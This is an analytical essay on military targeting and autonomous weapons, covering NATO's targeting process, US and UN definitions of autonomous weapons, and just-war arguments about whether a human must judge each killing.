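# Human judgement over the use of force and the delegation of target selection to machines

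## What selecting a target means, and who does it

Target selection is the decision to attack a particular person or object, rather than just a type of person or object. An officer selects a target by marking a bridge on a map for destruction, and a rifleman does so by firing at someone in a trench. Armed forces have long expected the people who use force to judge whether each use is right and to answer for it afterwards. With some weapons, a person now only launches the weapon and specifies the type of target it may strike, while its sensors and software determine which particular target it strikes. Soldiers, lawyers, philosophers and governments disagree about whether someone who authorises a launch in this way has exercised the judgement that the use of force requires.

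The disagreement depends partly on how militaries carry out attacks. In a planned air strike, other people have usually chosen the target before the crew takes off. The popular picture of a soldier or pilot who sees an enemy, decides and fires is accurate for only some fighting.

### From a commander's aim to a strike

Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, traced how such a strike moves through NATO, using the alliance's doctrine, targeting courses and exercises, and conversations with more than fifty practitioners. The doctrine divides targeting into six phases. They overlap in practice, and staff often return to an earlier one, but their order shows where in the process targets are selected.

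Target selection starts before the first phase, when NATO's political council decides to intervene, sets the campaign's aims and approves "target sets", which are broad classes such as air defences, ground forces or supply depots. In phase one, the joint force commander turns those aims into military tasks. If the aim is to halt an armoured advance, one task might be to cut off its fuel.

Phase two, target development, is among the longest. Analysts study the enemy's fuel supply as a system and look for the point where damage would have the most effect. Ekelhof gives the example of an oil refinery, where a bomb on the wrong part could start a fire that endangers people nearby and ruins a plant the attacker may later have to pay for. This analysis can take months. Other staff then check that the intelligence is correct and that the site serves the enemy in the way the analysts think. They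 ask whether an attack would serve the commander's aim, whether it would be lawful, whether the site is politically or culturally sensitive, and what would happen if they left it alone.

The legal check starts from distinction, the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. The enemy's use of a civilian installation can make it a lawful target. A refinery that supplies only civilians, for example, would normally be protected, but it may become a lawful target if it fuels tanks.

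Staff also check the target against the rules of engagement, a military's own orders on when, where and against whom its members may use force. These can be stricter than the law. A government might forbid strikes near a border even if the law of war would permit them, and in a coalition each member can add its own restrictions.

The remaining targets go to a working group, which reviews them several times, and then to a board where legal and political advisers sit with representatives of the land, sea, air and special forces. The commander approves, rejects or suspends each target. The result is a ranked list of particular targets.

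In phase three, planners match each target with a weapon or some non-lethal means and estimate the harm to civilians. The legal rule of proportionality bans an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Software helps with the estimate, but the commander has to judge whether that harm would be excessive, and must rely on a forecast because nobody can be certain beforehand who will be in the street.

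In phase four the commander gives final approval and assigns the targets to units, and in phase five each unit repeats much of the planning in finer detail. Here too, those who plan or decide on an attack have a legal duty to take precautions, which include verifying the target, choosing means that spare civilians where feasible, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be legally protected. Execution follows, which military staff divide into six steps: finding the target, fixing its position, tracking it, targeting it, engaging it and assessing the result. Nobody fires before the "engage" step, and the steps leading up to it serve as a final check, for example on whether the depot is still at its listed location and whether a school bus has just pulled up outside. In phase six staff assess whether the strike worked and whether it was lawful, and their findings inform the next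 phase one.

Many people helped select the depot: the council approved its class, analysts found it, a board discussed it and the commander put it on the list. The aircrew who release the bomb may have had the least to do with the choice. Ekelhof argues on these grounds that target selection runs through several phases and need not be directly connected to the use of a weapon, and estimates that intelligence staff perform roughly 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. People who debate autonomous weapons look mainly at execution, which on this account is one stage of a long process, and often not the stage at which anybody chose the target.

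The account has limits, some of which Ekelhof states. It describes NATO practice, which is mostly Western. It leaves out self-defence, where troops have no time for boards and lists. It also depends on a stock of prepared targets, and Ekelhof warns that a force that begins a war with few of them might run out within days or weeks and fall back on reacting to events. Moving targets are a further difficulty, because analysts can locate a depot in advance but someone has to pick out a tank on the day.

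Not every decision in the chain is a selection in the sense defined above. When the council approves "ground forces" as a target set, it approves a kind of target. Someone or something must still select a particular target of that kind before the explosion. In the planned strike on the depot, people do this on paper, perhaps weeks ahead, whereas an autonomous weapon does it after launch.

### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

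United States policy classifies weapons by who selects the target. The U.S. Department of Defense's governing directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". Engaging a target means using force against it. A weapon counts as autonomous even if an operator watches it and can stop it. As Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, the 2012 version had "human operator" instead of "operator". The Department removed "human" but defined an operator as a person, so the substance is unchanged.

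A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. It may still track possible targets, bring them to the operator's attention, time the shot and steer itself to the target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the American categories to a common shorthand. A human is "in the loop" with a semi-autonomous weapon, "on the loop" when supervising an autonomous one, and "out of the loop" when an autonomous weapon runs unsupervised. The directive permits all three, subject to "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require anyone to approve each target.

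The operator has to select either a single target or a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Specifying a model of tank is not enough, because that covers any tank of that type.

The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can be fine, as "fire and forget" missiles show. Nobody guides these missiles after launch, and some kinds lock on to a target only once they are in the air. The Department of Defense still classes them as semi-autonomous, provided that crews follow procedures to make it as likely as possible that only the selected target is in view when the seeker switches on. The classification therefore depends as much on the crew's conduct as on the missile. If a crew fires early and carelessly down a crowded road, the missile may hit a truck that nobody selected.

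Governments took much longer to agree on a common description. A group of experts working under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting arms that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately, adopted one by consensus on 4 September 2026. Aurel Sari quotes and analyses it in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the international-law blog EJIL:Talk!. The group characterised a lethal autonomous weapon as one or more weapons combined with other technology and "operating together" as a system "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with fatal results, without a human operator intervening.

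The experts and the Pentagon agree on the distinction between a kind of target and a particular target. The group's draft of the previous December, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), already provided that a weapon stays within the characterisation when a human operator only sets the parameters of its targets. It falls outside when the people who plan, decide on or carry out the attack determine the specific target or specific group of targets. On the last day, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, recorded how the group understood "specific group of targets". According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, it means a group that those people have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If they name only a class and the system determines which members to strike, the system remains within the characterisation.

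The two texts treat intention differently. In US policy a weapon is semi-autonomous if it "is intended to" engage only selected targets. The chair recorded that, for the UN text, only what a system is capable of doing matters, not its purpose or primary function. Yet the exception for specific targets depends on what people do in a given attack, which is hard to reconcile with a test of capability. The same missile could fall outside the characterisation when a crew picks out a vehicle for it, and inside when the crew gives it a stretch of road to search.

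States disputed other parts of the wording until the final week. The UN's automatic transcript of that week's first day, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records the United States asking for an explicit reference to lethal force. France opposed any definition of lethality, arguing that international humanitarian law contains none, and read the text as covering weapons that damage objects as well as weapons that kill. The final wording mentions loss of life, but the chair applied "capable of" to the manner of engagement too, so a weapon built to destroy tanks presumably counts if it can also kill the crew. South Africa wanted the text to cover weapons that can "positively identify" a target, hoping to build reliability into the characterisation. The adopted sentence omits "positively", which is probably better, because the word might have excluded weapons too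 crude to identify anything positively.

Sari worries mainly about networks. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". The United States rejected that phrase, and the chair maintained that its replacement, "operating together", means the same, which Sari doubts. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a vehicle, a computer elsewhere may process the data and any of several launchers may fire, and the combination can change from hour to hour. Read literally, the new wording could make a sensor part of an autonomous weapon merely because its data might feed one, and states might then have to put the sensor through the legal review required for new weapons. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the characterisation is descriptive and does not prejudice later ones.

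### One column, three ways to stop it

Suppose a commander wants to stop an enemy armoured column on a road. The commander could send a pilot who picks out vehicles by eye and attacks them. Another option is to fire a missile at a vehicle that someone has identified, perhaps through a drone's camera from many miles away. The commander could also launch a weapon instructed to strike any tank inside a marked area for the next two hours.

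The pilot's attack and the missile strike both rest on specific authorisation, which is a person's approval of an attack on an identified target or group of targets. The commander may have approved the column as a group and left the choice of vehicles to the pilot. A person can give specific authorisation without being near the target or seeing it. The person who approves the missile's target may never come near it, and the commander who put a fuel depot on a list from headquarters also gave specific authorisation.

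The two-hour weapon relies on deployment authorisation, which is a person's approval to activate a weapon that will itself find and strike targets of a stated kind within set limits. Here the limits are the marked area and the two hours. A target profile defines the kind of target by the sensor pattern that triggers a strike, such as the shape or heat of a tank. The weapon is autonomous under both the US definition and the UN characterisation. The commander has one column in mind, but the instructions cover tanks in general. If a second unit drives into the area after ninety minutes, its tanks will fit the profile too. A tank whose crew is trying to surrender may also fit it, although soldiers who have surrendered are *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight and protected from attack.

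The size of the area and the length of time matter a good deal. If the commander knows that only the column can reach that stretch of road in the next five minutes, and limits the weapon to that place and time, the order comes close to an order to attack the column. It does not come close if the weapon is allowed to operate across a whole valley for an afternoon.

Tanks make this an easier case than many. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) distinguishes objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, from objects that are military only because of their location, purpose or present use. A bus that carried troops in the morning may be carrying only civilians by the time a weapon reaches it. That risk is much lower with tanks. If something is wrong with deployment authorisation even here, the danger of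 hitting a civilian object by mistake cannot be the only problem.

Suppose the weapon works. Within two hours it destroys six tanks, all in the column, and harms nobody else. The pilot would have chosen the same six. The commander judged the road, the hours, the kind of target and the likely danger to civilians, but nobody decided to attack any particular tank with its crew inside. Does the absence of that decision make a moral difference?

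## The soldier as a judge of force in military ethics and professional norms

Military ethics has long expected soldiers to do more than launch weapons where they are told. A soldier who has permission to fire still has to decide whether to fire, and may have to answer for that decision later. If soldiers made no such judgement, delegating target selection to machines would make little difference. Theologians, philosophers, courts and army staffs have all shaped the norm that soldiers should exercise judgement, but they disagree about how much.

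### What a soldier has to judge

A rifleman at a checkpoint who sees a car approaching too fast has to judge who is inside, because an attacker is a lawful target and a family that missed the sign is not. Even if the driver looks like an attacker, there may still be time for a shout or a warning shot. If the rifleman has to shoot, he or she must weigh the possible harm to passengers and to people in the houses behind the car. The legal principles of distinction and proportionality limit whom the rifleman may shoot and how much harm to bystanders is acceptable. The rifleman may also hold fire when the rules allow a shot, perhaps because something about the driver does not fit an attack. The law of war does not oblige anyone to take every lawful shot, though an order may oblige a soldier to fire.

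Rules of engagement leave much to the soldier's judgement. The standing American rules let troops use force in self-defence against a hostile act or a show of hostile intent, which means a threat of imminent force, though "imminent" does not have to mean immediate. Commanders may list warning signs for a particular theatre, but someone on the spot still has to weigh the facts available at that moment and decide, for example, whether a man digging beside a road at night is burying a bomb or clearing a ditch.

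Different rules apply once the authorities have declared an enemy force hostile. Troops may then attack its members as soon as they have identified them, whatever those members are doing, unless they are *hors de combat*. The armoured column described earlier would normally come under rules of this kind, which is why a target profile can be so useful there. It would be much less useful at the checkpoint, where the rifleman needs to know what a stranger is about to do.

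### Conscience and cause

Early Christian writers on war worried more about the soldier's motives than about the choice of target. Augustine, writing around the start of the fifth century, thought the real evils of war were cruelty, vengefulness and the lust for power. He was lenient about the cause, holding that a just man serving a bad king could fight without guilt because his position obliged him to obey. In *The City of God* he compared a person who kills on proper authority to a sword in someone else's hand, which makes no judgement of its own.

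A writer in Commonweal credits Thomas Aquinas with the classic formulation of the just-war tradition. In the thirteenth century, Aquinas made right intention a condition of a just war, alongside proper authority and a just cause. He also applied the idea to individuals. A soldier fighting the enemy may intend to kill, which a private person acting in self-defence may not, but the soldier sins if moved by private hatred. The same shot could therefore be right or wrong depending on the soldier's motive. Only the soldier can check that motive, though the check has little to do with who the target is.

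The modern account owes most to the philosopher Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Walzer held soldiers responsible for how they fight, and political leaders responsible for the war itself, whose justice is, in his phrase, "the king's business". This division leads to the moral equality of combatants, the doctrine that soldiers on both sides may kill one another if they keep the rules of war, whichever side's cause is just. Barry and Christie explain the reasoning in *The Moral Equality of Combatants*. Everyone starts out immune from deliberate attack, but a soldier, even a conscript, has allowed himself to become "a dangerous man" and has exchanged that immunity for a licence to kill other combatants. The enemy may still fight back, so each side may resist the other without doing wrong.

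Jeff McMahan, the doctrine's most influential critic, denies that people lose their immunity merely by being dangerous. A police officer who shoots at a murderer in the middle of a massacre is dangerous to the murderer but has lost no rights. If the murderer shoots back and kills the officer, he commits another wrongful killing. McMahan thinks the same holds in war. Soldiers who defend their country by fair means have done nothing to make themselves liable to attack, so the aggressor's soldiers wrong them by killing them. Those soldiers may have an excuse, since many act under duress or believe false claims about the war. An excuse does not make the killing permissible, however, and Barry and Christie report that McMahan accuses the doctrine's defenders of confusing excuse with permission. McMahan also worries that governments can recruit more easily for unjust wars when people believe that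 soldiers do no wrong by taking part.

Others have defended moral equality on new grounds. Thomas Hurka argues that people who volunteer for military service, on either side, accept that the enemy may kill them, though this argument fits conscripts poorly. Yitzhak Benbaji compares soldiers to boxers, who give up their right not to be hit by stepping into the ring. David Estlund holds that a soldier should not override the state when its institutions are properly examining whether the war is just, but this does not cover the soldiers of a dictator who does not examine the question.

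This dispute affects what a soldier has to judge. On Walzer's account, the rifleman can leave judgement of the war's cause to others, and an enemy's membership of the armed forces normally settles whether killing is permissible. Walzer acknowledged that war "overrides individuality" and makes it impossible to attend to each person's moral standing as we would like. On McMahan's account, liability depends on each person's responsibility for an unjust threat, which nobody can determine by looking through a rifle sight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most critics of Walzer's kind of view would leave the law of war substantially as it is, but think that individuals should follow their conscience when it clashes with the law. In practice, this demand applies mainly to the decision to take part in a war, and much less to the choice between one enemy soldier and another. A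 further argument, that soldiers give up their immunity only to other human beings, bears more directly on machines and belongs with the view that a person must judge each killing.

### Orders, discretion and rank

A soldier must by law refuse a manifestly unlawful order, and cannot use the order as a defence after carrying it out. Lieutenant William Calley tried this defence, but a court martial convicted him in 1971 of murdering at least twenty-two Vietnamese villagers at My Lai. An appeal court upheld the conviction in 1973, reasoning that anyone of ordinary sense would have known that an order to kill unresisting villagers was unlawful. A writer in The New York Review of Books took the case as proof that soldiers can commit murder, even though nobody may censure them for killing enemies. The same writer praised the German general Erwin Rommel for burning Hitler's order to kill enemy troops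 found behind German lines.

The duty to refuse unlawful orders applies only when an order is manifestly unlawful, such as an order to shoot prisoners. It does not require a private to second-guess a commander's estimate of how many civilians an air strike might kill.

Above that minimum, military thinkers have usually tied judgement to rank. In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), the political scientist Samuel Huntington described the officer as a professional, comparable to a doctor or lawyer, whose expertise is the management of violence. In Huntington's view, enlisted soldiers practise a trade, applying violence but not managing it. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) describes the political side of Huntington's theory as a bargain in which the military stays out of politics in return for autonomy over decisions in war.

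The US Army now counts every rank as part of the profession. Its 2019 leadership manual, *ADP 6-22*, ties the profession's special character to "the ethical application of violence on a large scale" and says that public trust earns a profession "autonomy and discretion", with some outside oversight. The oaths in the manual still differ by rank. Enlisted soldiers swear to obey the President and the officers above them, according to regulations and military law. Officers swear to support the Constitution and discharge their duties faithfully, and their oath contains no explicit promise to obey orders.

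The Army also has a practical reason to want subordinates to think for themselves. Under mission command, a superior states the aim of an operation and leaves subordinates to choose the means. The US Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019) traces the approach to Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857 and believed that no plan could be relied on much beyond the first clash with the enemy's main force. Moltke issued only essential orders and left tactical details to the people on the spot. He thought that a commander who kept intervening took over other people's work and could not do all of it. The modern manual gives much the same reason, that no single person knows enough to make every important decision in a battle or could keep up with them all.

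Practice has not always matched this. The US Army quoted General Stephen Townsend, then head of its training command, as admitting that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere". In a 2025 thesis summarised in Air University's *Mission Command*, Major Salvatore Corrado explains how the volume of data from advanced command systems can also weaken subordinates' initiative and erode trust between levels of command.

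Mission command is a partial precedent for deployment authorisation. In both, the commander approves an aim without choosing the particular targets. Under mission command, however, the Army expects whoever receives the order to make ethical decisions and account for them to the commander. The commander also remains responsible, since the Army's manual allows commanders to delegate authority but not responsibility. When a commander uses an autonomous weapon, that responsibility remains, but no subordinate judges the particular target.

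How much each person judges also depends on the mission. In NATO's planned strike on the fuel depot, the commander judges the expected civilian harm and the pilot makes a last check. A pilot supporting troops under fire has a harder task and may have to pick out one building from a description over the radio.

A howitzer crew usually judges much less than a rifleman does. A forward observer sees the target, other soldiers turn the observer's report into settings for the gun, and the gunners may never learn what they hit. Even so, American artillery practice lets anyone on the gun line who sees something dangerous call a halt to firing. Riflemen often see the person they are shooting at, but they have little time and may know little about the wider battle. Walzer, quoted in *Why Walzer, Still*, thought that junior officers and foot soldiers "make the toughest moral decisions".

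### Soldiers who held their fire

Walzer collected five accounts, from letters and memoirs, of soldiers who chose not to shoot an exposed enemy. In 1917 the poet Wilfred Owen and his comrades lined a bank to meet a German attack, and found one German running towards them with his head down and his arms stretched out. He looked so comical that nobody fired, and he soon became a prisoner. Robert Graves, sniping from a hidden position in the same war, saw a German taking a bath about seven hundred yards away. Graves disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to a sergeant, who killed the German.

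George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, spared a half-dressed man who was running along the top of a trench holding up his trousers. Orwell had come to shoot fascists but felt this man was a fellow creature, though he also admitted to being a poor shot. At Anzio, in the Second World War, Raleigh Trevelyan told one of his men to scare away rather than shoot a German who had wandered into their line of fire at sunrise, apparently enjoying the morning.

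Emilio Lussu, an Italian lieutenant in the First World War, was aiming at an Austrian officer when the man lit a cigarette. Lussu believed in the war and knew his duty was to fire, but he did not. He asked his corporal to take the shot, and the corporal also refused. Lussu reasoned that leading a thousand men against another thousand was fighting, but singling out one unsuspecting man and killing him was murder.

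That reasoning depends on target selection. Lussu had attacked those trenches many times without this scruple, which came to him only when he had to choose a particular man. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon never has to make that choice and so may never feel the reluctance that stopped Lussu. One could count that as a loss, or as relief from a feeling that interferes with a soldier's duty.

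Walzer did not think these soldiers were obliged to hold back. Shooting the bather or the smoker would have broken no rule, because soldiers belong to a class trained and armed to fight, and they may be attacked even while they rest. Sparing them was a kindness that carried risks. Trevelyan's sergeant complained that the German's friends would now learn where the British trenches were.

These five stories show that someone looking at a particular enemy can find a reason to spare him that is not in any law or order. The reason was usually a small detail, such as a cigarette or a pair of trousers, that had no bearing on whether the man was a lawful target. A weapon built to recognise enemy soldiers would probably have struck most of these men. Orwell thought that such things happened constantly in war, though Walzer wondered how he knew, and five stories, several by famous writers, cannot establish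 how often soldiers behave like this.

Walzer expected more of soldiers when civilians were at risk. One of his examples is Frank Richards, a British soldier who had to clear cellars in a French village during the First World War. As The Past's *War Classics* explains, it was safest to throw bombs in without warning, but Richards chose to call out first. At one cellar, he and another soldier shouted twice, heard nothing and were about to throw when a young woman answered. In Walzer's view, soldiers owe it to civilians to accept some risk of this kind, whereas Graves owed the bather nothing.

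### A wrong decision in Afghanistan

A conscientious person can still judge badly. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. They were twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight, had already taken casualties and had climbed from seven thousand to ten thousand feet. Radio intercepts indicated the enemy was tracking them and closing in. Snipers with high-powered scopes reported enemy movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, wounding two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

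Ramos still wants a person to decide. He accepts that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome that day. He also accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to cause errors, but he objects to using them in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers work out which from behaviour, context and social cues. Ramos argues that computers cannot make this judgement because they only compare pixels with patterns they have learned.

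His story supports only part of this. Ramos, the snipers and the machine-gun team all misread the scene, so the episode is not evidence that people identify targets better than machines. The claim that AI cannot replace human judgement in close combat is also partly a prediction about software, and it could turn out to be wrong as software improves. The story better supports the point about responsibility. Ramos had approved fire at a particular place, based on reports he chose to trust, and could say exactly which decision had been wrong. An officer who had activated an autonomous weapon to search the ridgeline could also accept blame, but it would be for the decision to activate the weapon.

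In October 2023, Lushenko tested the views of other officers in an experiment at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, whose students include future generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that the Army was using in a large war. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including the technology's purpose and precision, how much control a person kept, and how many civilians died. The officers rated their trust in the technology from one to five, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from zero to one.

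Officers trusted technology more when it was more precise. Their average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technology, 0.62 for the middle level and 0.59 for the least precise. They rated their trust at 0.68 for technology used to collect intelligence and 0.66 for technology used for protection, both higher than for technology used in strikes. They also preferred systems that left a person some control, and systems under international regulation. Lushenko, writing for the Modern War Institute, reported nearly one hundred good-quality responses, which yielded more than eight hundred ratings. He cautioned that this was a convenience sample and did not represent the US military.

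These results count against the idea that officers defer to machines, at least when they have time to think, as they do when answering a questionnaire. They do not show whether the officers think a person must select each target. Lushenko defined trust as the expectation that a technology will perform reliably, so an officer could trust a weapon completely and still think it wrong to let the weapon choose whom to kill.

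### Drill, obedience and fear

This account may overestimate soldiers' judgement. Armies drill recruits to act without stopping to think, punish them for disobedience, and then send them into battle tired and frightened. Heller (2023) similarly contends that critics of autonomous weapons, whether they argue from principle or from consequences, assume that human soldiers perceive the world accurately and understand it rationally. Ramos's platoon did not meet that standard after twenty hours of fighting, and neither did the air-defence crews who have shot down friendly aircraft.

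The most famous evidence about how soldiers behave under fire comes from the US Army historian S.L.A. Marshall, who claimed in *Men Against Fire* (1947) that no more than 15 to 20 per cent of American infantrymen fired their weapons in combat. He blamed an inner resistance to killing, of which the soldier was usually unaware. American Heritage recounts that his admirers credited him with quantifying something people had only vaguely sensed. If he was right, most riflemen were neither obeying orders nor weighing whether a shot was right.

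Engen (2011), in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, doubts both the figure and the explanation. Marshall claimed to have interviewed more than six hundred rifle companies, but at the pace he described, the interviews would have continued well after the war ended. He had no time for repeat interviews, so even accurate figures would not show whether the same men held back in every battle. On his first assignment, at Makin Island in 1943, Marshall watched nervous troops shoot at anything that moved. He later wrote that he had chosen not to report this because he already believed too little firing was the more serious problem.

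Canadian records are evidence against Marshall's claim of widespread non-firing. Engen read questionnaires that 161 infantry officers completed within weeks of leaving combat. A review of the resulting book, *Against A Noble Lie*, quotes his finding that "not one officer recorded the slightest complaint" of too little fire. The officers worried more about too much fire. British and Canadian weapons specialists studied more than a hundred rifle companies in north-west Europe in 1944 and 1945, and they do not seem to have noticed widespread non-firing either. The absence of complaints does not prove that soldiers were firing, and Engen acknowledges some reports, mostly American and independent of Marshall, that treated non-firing as a problem.

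Soldiers may hold fire for reasons other than a horror of killing. They may be afraid or exhausted, see no target, or want to avoid provoking the enemy. They may also be following their training. Canadian instructors taught men to wait until a shot would count, because firing early wasted ammunition and gave away their position. *Killing for their Country* (Engen, 2012) finds little support in biology, psychology or military history for an innate resistance to killing.

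Marshall's claims have been discredited, but that does not mean riflemen weigh each shot. Soldiers who fire wildly out of fear exercise little judgement, and those who wait for the order to fire leave the timing to someone else. The sociologist Samuel Stouffer and colleagues surveyed American troops during the Second World War about the mistakes of inexperienced men. Among new replacements, shooting before they could see a target was far more common than freezing, and experienced soldiers made both mistakes much less often. Soldiers seem to acquire judgement under fire through training and experience, and until they do, their leaders partly exercise it for them.

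This evidence is compatible with the norm, which is a standard for how soldiers should behave and not a prediction of how they will. To convict Calley, a court needed to believe only that he could have recognised the order as unlawful and refused it, not that most lieutenants reason well under pressure. But people who want a human to select each target because humans judge well need to show that humans do so under fire and with little time. Those who think a person owes the target a decision, even a poor one, do not need to show this.

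## The view that a human must judge each killing

Some opponents of autonomous weapons think that a person must judge each killing before it happens. They would object to a weapon that spent two hours hunting tanks on a road, even if it struck only those a pilot would have chosen, because nobody would have judged whether to kill the people inside.

Some objections to autonomous weapons would apply even if the weapons never hit civilians by mistake. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins call these objections deontological, meaning that they hold even where such weapons would achieve a just aim with the fewest deaths on every side. Critics also worry about mistakes, but that worry shrinks as weapons improve. Philosophers and political theorists have offered at least six arguments for requiring a human decision, and these do not all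 count against the same weapons.

### Judges and soldiers

Peter Asaro, a philosopher who helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, argues that somebody has to interpret the legal rules on distinction and proportionality in each case, rather than apply them like instructions. Civilians, for example, lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under the Red Cross's guidance, a soldier who suspects this has to ask whether the civilian's act is likely to do serious enough harm, whether it would cause that harm directly, and whether its purpose is to help one side against the other. Someone who shoots at soldiers to protect his family from an unlawful attack does not meet the last condition.

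Asaro compares the decision to kill with a judge's decision. A defendant has a right to due process, which for Asaro means a right to question the rules, to dispute whether they fit the case, and to appeal to another person's understanding. He argues that a computer would take that right away even if it always reached the same verdict as a good judge, because human judgement is itself part of justice. The law of war likewise requires soldiers to consider the lives at stake. Only a responsible agent can have that duty, so an officer can delegate it to a subordinate but not to a machine. Asaro concludes that a person must make an informed and considered decision about those lives in every use of force.

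A human operator who is poorly trained and presses a button for each target on a list does not meet this standard either. Asaro wants the operator to have training, information and time to deliberate, and to be accountable for the result. If a machine proved better than soldiers at telling civilians from combatants, Asaro would use it to advise them.

The best reply is that most attacks in war are unlike trials. A pilot attacking a tank does not give its crew a hearing or judge what they have done, because the law allows an attack on them as members of the enemy's forces. Once someone has identified the vehicle as an enemy tank, little remains to interpret apart from signs of surrender and the danger to civilians nearby. A defender of autonomous weapons can also accept Asaro's conclusion and say that the commander made the informed and considered decision at launch. The comparison with a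 court is more convincing for people whose status depends on what they are doing, such as the man digging beside a road at night.

### Rules, reasons and the sociopathic soldier

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that nobody can write moral judgement down as a finite set of rules, and they point out that philosophers of rival schools agree. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, thought that every rule of conduct needs exceptions, and followers of Kant need judgement to work out which principle they are acting on. If a machine can only follow rules that people have written for it, it cannot exercise moral judgement.

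Better sensors would not solve this problem. Soldiers make an empirical mistake when they take a camera for a gun, a practical one when they react too slowly, and a moral one when they know all the facts but weigh them wrongly. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser expect machines to make far fewer empirical and practical mistakes than people, but still to make moral ones.

This argument is weaker in one respect now that engineers train many systems on examples instead of writing out every rule. If people can acquire moral judgement without learning a complete list of rules, the lack of such a list does not show that a machine could never match them.

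The three philosophers have a second argument that would apply even to a machine that always reached the right answer. Like Augustine and Aquinas, they hold that it matters why a soldier kills. To act for a reason, an agent must have beliefs and desires, or at least see some fact as counting in favour of the act. They think machines can do neither, so a machine cannot kill for the right reasons.

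Purves, Jenkins and Strawser support this with the case of a sociopathic soldier who follows every rule of war and kills only lawful targets, but does not act for moral reasons. They expect most people to feel uneasy about sending him to fight, however good his record, and they think an autonomous weapon resembles him. Armies do recruit some sociopaths because screening misses them, but Purves and his co-authors see a large difference between failing to keep a few out and adopting a policy of sending many to war.

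They hold that the absence of right reasons always counts heavily against using an autonomous weapon, but that a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh it.

Purves and Jenkins themselves identified a weakness in this argument in their later paper with Skerker. A machine that cannot act for the right reasons also cannot act for the wrong ones, so if most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern for motives would favour replacing them with machines. The sociopath may also make people uneasy because they suspect that he will break the rules once nobody is watching, and a weapon with a well-tested record need not raise that suspicion.

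### Respect between enemies

Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* builds on Thomas Nagel's essay "War and Massacre" (1972). Nagel thought that whatever we intentionally do to another person must be "aimed at him as a subject", which Sparrow takes to require a relation between persons even in war. A rifleman who checks whether a figure is a civilian acknowledges that the figure may have a right not to be shot, and so treats him as a person. Sparrow thinks that only a moral agent can acknowledge someone in this way. If a machine picks the target, nobody has decided that this particular person should die, and the required relation is missing.

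Sparrow himself gives the best reply. If the robot is not a moral agent, we might regard it as a tool the officer uses to kill, and the relation would then hold between the officer and the people the officer means to kill. The officer does not know who they are, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates. Sparrow has doubts about calling a machine a mere tool while its supporters praise the complex decisions it makes unaided. He has also argued elsewhere that there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible for the deaths such weapons cause. But he accepts that at least some autonomous weapons in development seem to have no agency.

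He therefore falls back on convention, since what counts as respect for an enemy depends partly on shared understandings. Mutilating a corpse causes the dead soldier no suffering, yet people regard it as a war crime because of the contempt it expresses, and ideas about what counts as mutilation can change. Sparrow argues that most people already see sending a robot to kill as a similar expression of contempt. The commander would then have a relation with the people the robot kills, but a disrespectful one. Sparrow thinks this justifies a treaty banning the weapons, though he admits that it leaves the case against them "much weaker than critics might prefer".

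Skerker and colleagues find even this unconvincing. They argue that poison gas and napalm are evil in themselves because they cause gratuitous suffering, which an autonomous weapon need not do. They also read Nagel differently, as saying that an attacker respects an enemy by targeting him for something he chose to do, such as becoming a soldier, and not for his ethnicity or for happening to be in a certain area. A machine that attacked only armed personnel could do that.

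### What soldiers give up, and to whom

Skerker and colleagues think Sparrow has noticed a real wrong but has not found its source. They look for it in the moral equality of combatants, and in particular in what soldiers give up when they enlist. Their argument has seven steps:

1. Everyone starts with a right that others not kill them.
2. People who volunteer for military service cede part of that right to enemy soldiers who keep the rules of war and serve a basically just state. Both sides gain, because each can defend its own people and the rules spare soldiers needless suffering.
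3. Volunteers do not cede the right to everyone. An ordinary civilian who kills a law-abiding soldier still wrongs him.
4. By ceding the right, a soldier gives the enemy a permission, and only a being that can have duties can have a permission.
5. Such a being must understand moral rules as moral rules, which requires a grasp of the value of human life. People get this from having projects of their own and knowing that they will die.
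6. A machine has no projects and no sense of its own mortality. It might keep the rules of war perfectly without understanding why they matter.
7. Soldiers therefore cannot have ceded their right to a machine, and a commander who has permission to attack them cannot pass it to one.

Skerker and colleagues "model" soldiers as having ceded the right, though no soldier literally agrees to do so. They do this because there is no international authority to decide definitively which side's war is just and let only that side fight.

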